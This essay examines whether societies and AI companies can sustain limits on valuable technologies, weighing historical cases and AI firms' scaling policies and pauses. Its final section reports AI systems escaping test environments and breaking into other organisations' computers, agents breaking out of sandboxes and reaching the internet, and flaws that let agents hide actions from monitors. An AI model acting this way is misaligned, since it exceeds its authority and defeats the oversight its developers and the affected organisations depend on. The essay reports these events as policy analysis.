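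Spending then depends partly on investors' patience. AI developers already pay for much of their computing with outside investment instead of revenue, so a fall in investors' confidence could cut spending before any customers left. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. Customers' willingness to pay for better models would also matter more, because investors are putting in money now in the hope of that revenue.

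### Could AI do the research itself?

New ideas take more and more research effort to find, but so far that effort has grown enough to keep up. Most of the added effort came from people. AI could add much more, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. Each better model might then speed up work on the next. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

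Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, show that it need not. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

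Here *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort, and *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the effect of efficiency on the index, which they assume equals that of computing power. They set *r* at 1 because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled each year. So *u* must exceed about 0.15, which means each point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

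They estimate that it has been doing less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 5 or 6 per cent, then about 3 per cent, and so on, until the total is a little more than twice the original gain.

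This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates, so the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for settling the question. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. But if most of the fourfold gain came with the last nine of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 15 per cent, at the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 per cent, below the 9 per cent already observed.

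Laboratories have published other signs of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, though it calls full self-improvement "not inevitable". The company reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Mythos Preview's decisions about research were better than its researchers' 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

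These figures come from companies that sell the models, and some are stronger evidence than others. Lines of code are weak evidence, because among GitHub developers a large rise in code led to a much smaller rise in finished releases. OpenAI's figure measures what the company spends on AI assistance, not what it gets in return. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because choosing what to try next might otherwise hold up the rest of the work.

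The writer and technologist Ramez Naam has long doubted that automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion. In 2014 he pointed out that Intel was already a kind of superhuman designer, with thousands of engineers using computers to design better computers, yet this had not led to runaway progress. He also argued that if a mind twice as capable is much more than twice as hard to design, each round of self-improvement takes longer than the one before. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

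The Intel comparison fits the finding that chip research needed 18 times the effort. It is less convincing for AI, because Intel could not copy its engineers and a better chip did only part of their work. His argument about difficulty is sound, but whether it applies depends on the same unknown quantities as the economists' formula. Flat results on research tasks would be better evidence than the amount of code written, if those tasks resemble the work that limits progress.

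Automation could also speed up research for a time and then stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the cost of training would only halve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) predicts that agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can test ideas cheaply. It predicts that they will have more trouble improving the main training on text, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

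Large experiments need computing power as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If many more automated researchers had to share the same chips, most would be waiting for results. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so software alone might keep speeding up progress even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. This is plausible, but the savings seen so far came while developers were also buying much more hardware.

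Two of the nine economists wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if enough work happens in parallel and researchers can build on one another's results. Automated research could therefore keep cost from limiting progress for a long time, even if ideas become no easier to find.

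Even then, developers would probably want more data centres. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 such projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, cancelled projects were worth $85 billion. Local opposition can therefore stop projects that companies are ready to build, even when physics and the price of chips would allow them.

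## Has any valuable technology been held back by choice?

Step 3 of the argument claims that no self-imposed limit lasts. A counterexample must be a feasible technology that somebody was able to use and stood to gain a great deal from, even after paying for it, but held back from using because of concern about harm. A technology that failed because it cost too much or nobody wanted it does not count. Nor does a data centre blocked by people who live nearby, because they stop only one building, and the company can often put it somewhere else.

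AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project also requires that the harm would not have fallen directly on whoever held back. This excludes a company that drops a product for fear of lawsuits, because it is only protecting its profits. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three candidates for the project in 2023: cooling the planet, nuclear power, and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines.

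### Cooling the planet

Aircraft could spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight, a form of geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as less solar power and perhaps poorer crops, might cost another $100 billion a year. A Royal Society report quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) found "robust evidence" that globally coordinated spraying could lower average temperatures, though scientists are unsure how the particles would form and affect clouds.

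No country has tried solar geoengineering. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an essay that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither had gone ahead by 2023. Heninger blames campaigns by environmental groups and opposition from most climate scientists, which makes funding scarce. The opponents' case is partly circular, because they object to tests of the method on the ground that nobody has shown it to be safe.

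Nobody could have collected the trillions, so the temptation was smaller than they suggest. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. For step 1, *b* is the country's own gain rather than the world's. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. An oil company might protect its business by paying for the spraying, but it would risk a public backlash. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of the three studies, gives this uncertainty over who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that the studies show strong resistance to temptation.

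The limit may also be weakening. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that people increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments. As warming does more damage, a single country will have more to gain from using geoengineering.

### Nuclear power

France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, closed its four plants by 1990 and has built none since. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Engineers in all three countries had access to much the same technology, so politics must explain a good deal of the difference.

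The United States made nuclear reactors very expensive, though it never banned them. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes during construction. American companies have completed only two reactors begun since 1978. A company that builds a gas plant because a reactor would cost too much is limited by cost, but if regulators raised that cost, the country set the limit itself. Other technologies that seem to have been held back by cost may also have been held back by earlier choices.

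To estimate what Americans gave up, Heninger assumes that, under better rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Generating a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from nuclear power instead of coal would then save $16 billion a year. It would also avoid about $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. The comparison with coal favors nuclear power, since gas has already replaced much of the coal. If nuclear power replaced gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and about 2,000 deaths a year would be avoided.

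The German figures are firmer because the closures took place. Heninger cites an estimate by three economists that shutting half the country's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. They put the benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, at $0.2 billion. Germany is a case of a rich country giving up something useful, although coal and gas replaced the lost electricity.

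The limit on nuclear power is also under pressure. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, a campaigning document, claims that the current nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power. If that is even half true, commercial demand is now weakening a limit that persisted despite thousands of deaths a year from coal smoke.

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

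In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose a small number of vaccinated volunteers to the disease, which is faster. During the pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part, but the first Covid-19 challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

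AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. This would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives in the United States alone, if the pandemic's losses were spread evenly over time. A second method puts the number of lives saved at only 20,000. Heninger also describes a faster plan, which he calls very speculative, that would have saved six months by exposing volunteers directly to people who were already ill. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another estimate, of one to eight months.

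The two-month figure depends on the researchers being ready by July 2020. But Heninger also says that preparing a challenge trial, which includes growing the virus to medical standards and finding a safe dose, takes at least eight months. Scientists identified the virus in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and two months of testing would have ended in November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. Without shortcuts, challenge trials might have saved no time.

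The study is more convincing about who made the decision. Pfizer and Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by selling vaccines two months earlier. But in the United States, review boards have to approve medical research on people, and their members don't share in the profit or prestige. They face blame if they approve a trial that goes wrong and hardly any if they delay a good one. Congress created these boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. A limit like this can hold against strong commercial pressure because the people under that pressure don't control it.

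### Cloning people and editing embryos

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries then outlawed human cloning, and nobody is known to have done it. The bans have lasted nearly thirty years, but there has been little pressure to break them. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the method on people would have risked many miscarriages and sick children. Few people would gain from a clone anyway, since couples have other ways to have children.

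Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change, is a harder test. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the law in 70 countries treats the practice as too dangerous. The United States relies on a provision of about a hundred words, attached by Congress to its spending bills every year, that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any proposal for a trial.

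The limit has held since then, but companies are preparing for its removal. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three start-ups that were considering embryo editing in 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. In September she told NPR that she hopes to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Preventive, another of the three, has looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard (2025).

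The technique is also improving. Hunt describes two laboratory studies from 2026 that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. It damaged chromosomes less than the older method, but both teams still found unintended changes and some embryos in which only some cells were edited. Estimates of when the procedure could be safe vary widely. In June 2025 a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive guessed three to five years, while three scientific societies thought the necessary research would take much more than a decade.

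Until then, safety is reason enough to wait, and waiting does little harm. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which found that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would be to couples whom testing could not help. The larger market would be for taller or cleverer children, though many experts doubt that editing could produce them. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that some parents would then edit their children reluctantly, because others were doing it. This would be step 2 of the argument applied to families, and the present ban has never been tested against that pressure.

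### A pause and a treaty

Biologists once paused some of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the risk. The American government issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 the company Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria.

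Asilomar was a success for restraint, as people often say, but the full pause lasted seven months, at a time when the field was small and no industry stood to lose money. The organisers always meant the pause to end once they had a safer way to continue. It shows that scientists can stop together for a while, but a critic of step 3 needs to show more than that.

Biological weapons, the precedent Bill Joy chose, have a longer record. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty but secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

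The Soviet programme shows how badly an agreement without inspections can fail. But the United States gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty, and there is little sign that it lost ground to the Soviet Union as a result, contrary to step 2. Nixon's advisers thought them unreliable on a battlefield, and he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So the precedent is better evidence that states will give up weapons they can do without than weapons they need.

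### Why passengers stopped flying faster than sound

Supersonic passenger flight looks like a technology that people had and abandoned. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, after surveys in which the public complained of noise (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, mostly across the Atlantic, and retired in 2003.

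The ban never applied to the open ocean, where any airline could have flown a successor to Concorde after 2003. None did, so cost must explain much of the lack of a successor. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and few people would pay the fares. But the ban also raised the cost of each aircraft, because a manufacturer that could not sell aircraft for overland routes had fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a design. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of cost from that of choice.

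On 2 July 2026, the FAA proposed to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) explains that aircraft could fly at any speed if their sonic boom produced a pressure of no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. Pilots can sometimes meet this limit by flying at a height and speed at which the air bends the boom back upwards. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) adds that regulators acknowledged in 1973 that the rule might change as the technology advanced. Their objection was to the noise, so little reason for the ban remained once engineers could reduce it. Limits on technology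 often end this way, and AI safety researchers would welcome the same outcome for limits on AI.

| Technology | Who stood to gain | What stopped it | For how long | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries, by about $10 billion a year each | Opposition to research | From 1974, when it was proposed, to the present | Cutting emissions, at much greater cost |
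| Nuclear power | Electricity users and people who breathe coal smoke | Votes, protests and safety rules | Since 1990 in Italy, since 2023 in Germany | Coal, gas and renewables |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Vaccine makers and the public | Medical ethics and slow preparation | About a year | Ordinary trials |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Law, and danger to the child | Since 1997 | Other ways to have children |
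| Heritable gene editing | A few couples now, perhaps many later | Law, and danger to the child | One known breach, in 2018 | Embryo testing, for most couples |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, later drug companies | A voluntary pause | Seven months | None for most of the work |
| Biological weapons | Armies | Renunciation and a treaty | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
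| Supersonic flight over the United States | Airlines and hurried passengers | Noise rules and cost | Since 1973, with repeal proposed in 2026 | Slower jets |

### Inventions that left few traces

The table may be short because people forget technologies that were never built. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and technology, makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, but abandoned plans get little attention, and later readers assume they would never have worked. Maas lists dozens of such plans. Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered spreading radioactive dust as a weapon but dropped the idea.

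Many of Maas's cases would fail the test set out above, as he partly concedes. Soviet officials stopped an early computer network through infighting, and American drivers chose petrol cars over electric ones partly because they thought petrol more manly. Neither group was worried about harm. Many historians consider one of his longest examples, a supposed 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, closer to strict control than to a ban. Japan also resembled Butler's Erewhon, since it had closed itself to most foreigners and faced no serious rival until American warships arrived in 1853.

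His best evidence concerns nuclear weapons. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 programmes to build them, and have abandoned most of these. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. Some of the states that gave up their programmes had an ally's bombs to protect them, and others gave way to American pressure. Still, in 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade, and more than sixty years later there are nine.

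### Does a substitute explain every case?

In the Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues anticipate examples like these. They argue that people can easily restrain a technology when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price, as coal and gas do in place of nuclear power. They concede that human cloning looks like a true exception, but note that it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with unique abilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit their spread. Their other examples are the printing press, which Catholic monarchs failed to control by censorship, and strong encryption, which the American government tried to restrict in the 1990s but gave up on within about five years.

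The reply about substitutes fits the table well. In nearly every row where the limit has lasted, people had another way to get most of what they wanted, or the gain was small or distant. The examples on the other side are weaker than they look, because the monarchs who censored printers used presses themselves, and the American government used strong encryption. They were trying to keep a technology from other people, which is different from forgoing it, and harder once the technology exists and is easy to copy. Only nuclear weapons bear directly on whether a state will forgo something powerful, and the record there is mixed.

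Drago's more basic objection is that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. If people develop a technology, the position's supporters can say that it offered a decisive advantage, and if people don't, that it offered no such advantage. Even when a technology has been missing for centuries, supporters can say that it will eventually arrive.

This criticism is a fair warning, but it goes too far. Anyone could have seen in 1987 that Italy had other sources of electricity, or in 1997 that clones take twenty years to grow up. These facts do not depend on what people later decided, so Barnett and colleagues are not simply inferring the advantage from the outcome. But they never say how quick "quick" is or how large "overwhelming" is, which leaves them free to decide case by case. Drago's reply that people can create substitutes is also a good one.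 Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades before either could compete with coal. If a substitute makes restraint possible, a society that wants restraint can fund the development of one.

The claim could be refuted only if it included numbers set in advance. For example, it could be that at least one of several rival states will use a feasible technology within twenty years, or sooner if the chance to gain from it would otherwise pass. This would apply only if the technology would bring one of those states a net gain of at least 1 per cent of its annual output within ten years, no substitute would bring half as much, and no enforced agreement binds all the rivals. These numbers are arbitrary, but anyone who believes the claim can choose others, as long as they do so before looking at the cases.

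By this standard, most of the cases above don't test the claim. The $10 billion a year that a large country might gain from geoengineering is about 0.03 per cent of American output. Gas already provides more than half the financial gain that Heninger expected from replacing coal with nuclear power. Covid-19 challenge trials come closest to a test. They could have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion, or between 4 and 9 per cent of American output in 2020, and no country ran them in time. At least one government was in enough of a hurry to run them, since Russia approved a vaccine that August before large trials had tested it. The case refutes this version of the claim if challenge trials really could have saved two months, but not if preparing for them would have used up that time. The claim would then survive, but without having passed a hard test.

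AI would be a hard test of the claim if it is as valuable as its developers expect. If rivals paused AI development for twenty years without an enforced agreement, that would refute the claim.

### What has helped restraint to last

Besides substitutes, several conditions recur in the cases that lasted. Restraint is easier to maintain when the people who decide do not share in the gains, as with medical review boards. It is also easier when they act early. A few climate scientists could hold back geoengineering because governments listened to them and no industry depended on the technology, though a single essay by Crutzen was enough to weaken the taboo. Blocking a technology's use can also slow its development. American companies built so few reactors that they had little chance to learn to build them cheaply, which made the next reactor easier to refuse.

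Accidents can quickly turn people against a technology, though not always sensibly. The Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 led Germany to give up its reactors, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation. Rules are also stronger when people think breaking them is shameful. AI Impacts suggests that if a drug company had infected volunteers against the rules, it might have been excluded from medicine altogether, a far worse penalty than a fine.

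Maas finds that states and companies have held back on their own more often when a project would take a long time and earn nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weak or missing in AI. Companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and several are doing so at once. AI Impacts points out that a forbidden training run would also be harder to recognise than a half-built nuclear power station.

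How much failure people can tolerate also matters. Two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, so a policy that prevents most reactors prevents most of the danger. If one AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough, because a single developer who ignored it could do the damage.

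## Have AI companies kept to the limits they set themselves?

Since 2018, several leading AI companies have promised to limit themselves in some way. They are close rivals, they expect very large gains, and no outside body can impose rules on all of them, so their record, though short, is a fair test of step 3.

If a company drops or loosens a limit, that supports the claim that the pressure to improve machines never stops, but only if the company did so because of competition and not because engineers had removed the danger. Keeping a limit is evidence against the claim only if the company gave up something it could have had.

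### Limits that loosened

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted the pause to cover every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies would not.

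In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company agreed. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter, so he was probably describing OpenAI's own schedule rather than making a concession. No company broke a commitment to the pause, because none had made one. The signatories had no way to assure any company that its rivals would stop too.

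In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. That October it declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the contest. The pledge probably cost Google a chance at that revenue, though the company also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

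Google deleted its list of forbidden uses of AI in February 2025. In *Responsible AI* (2025), a post on the company's website, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies. Google's reason is the one that step 3 predicts. However, the pledge restricted what Google would use AI for, not how capable its AI could become, and the company kept improving its models while the pledge was in force.

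OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the company must have at each. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

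This clause applies only if a rival has both made progress and been careless. It might discourage carelessness, since a company that neglects safeguards can expect OpenAI to loosen its own limits and so cannot count on keeping its advantage. But if two companies had clauses like this and each misjudged the other's safeguards, both could loosen their limits even though neither meant to go first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

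Anthropic made the strongest promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to pause training, delay release, or both if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

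Anthropic also said in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat the danger from other companies' models as part of the background risk when it judged its own. It wrote that the fact that other language models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had by then added a footnote, similar to an exception OpenAI had made, under which it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

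Anthropic dropped the general promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

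This is step 2 of the argument, made by a company that had once rejected its rivals' conduct as an excuse. Yet Anthropic added that the situation it described had not arisen. The promise had lasted 29 months, and the company withdrew it in anticipation of pressure.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in a post about the change. One was that it could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory trial ended. Another reason was that governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped.

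Anthropic's remaining reason was that it might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company that had promised to pause without such security would then have to stop indefinitely. So the old promise could have hurt Anthropic far more than it expected in 2023, even if its rivals had been no closer. But the damage from an indefinite stop would depend on those rivals, as the company's executives said. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

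Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model, there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Delaying with a safe lead fits the race model, and matching careful rivals fits the assurance game. But Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the situation it said it was preparing for.

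People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it was, and that some now consider such promises worthless. In the company's defence, it had said from the start that it would revise the policy. But it had also promised in 2023 to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It activated safeguards for the third in May 2025, and nine months later it described the higher levels as still "largely undefined", although it had changed what the levels meant in between. After version 3.0, Anthropic issued three more versions in about three months, and a rival or a regulator would have trouble relying on a limit that changes so often.

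The original policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the third level, it developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, credits such policies with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So Anthropic kept the limit where it was affordable and removed it where it might soon have been very expensive, as the claim would predict. But this also means that the expensive part of the promise was never tested.

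### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies then held back some of their work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

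OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, along with many smaller jobs that did not yet meet its new security standards. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

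OpenAI's framework called for it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company treated Astra as possibly Critical from 7 August and held back work until it met the new standards, so it seems to have kept to the purpose of that limit, at some expense. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release, which began that week.

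However, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and it was about to rewrite the rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said it was urgent to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". There is also a dispute about who was applying the rules. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

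OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and most other work in which they used tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded, sometimes by finding previously unknown flaws. After repairs, the company restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

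The evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

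OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A rival willing to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would not have known for those weeks that OpenAI had resumed. During the eleven-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, according to Reuters and the technology site 9to5Google. Both companies had trained their models earlier, so the launches were not a response to the pause, but neither company waited for OpenAI.

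Other companies, and OpenAI itself, held back in smaller ways. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet. He did not think the whole industry needed to slow down, and apparently saw delaying an unready model as ordinary good management.

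No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining for its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it will not start until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it, and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

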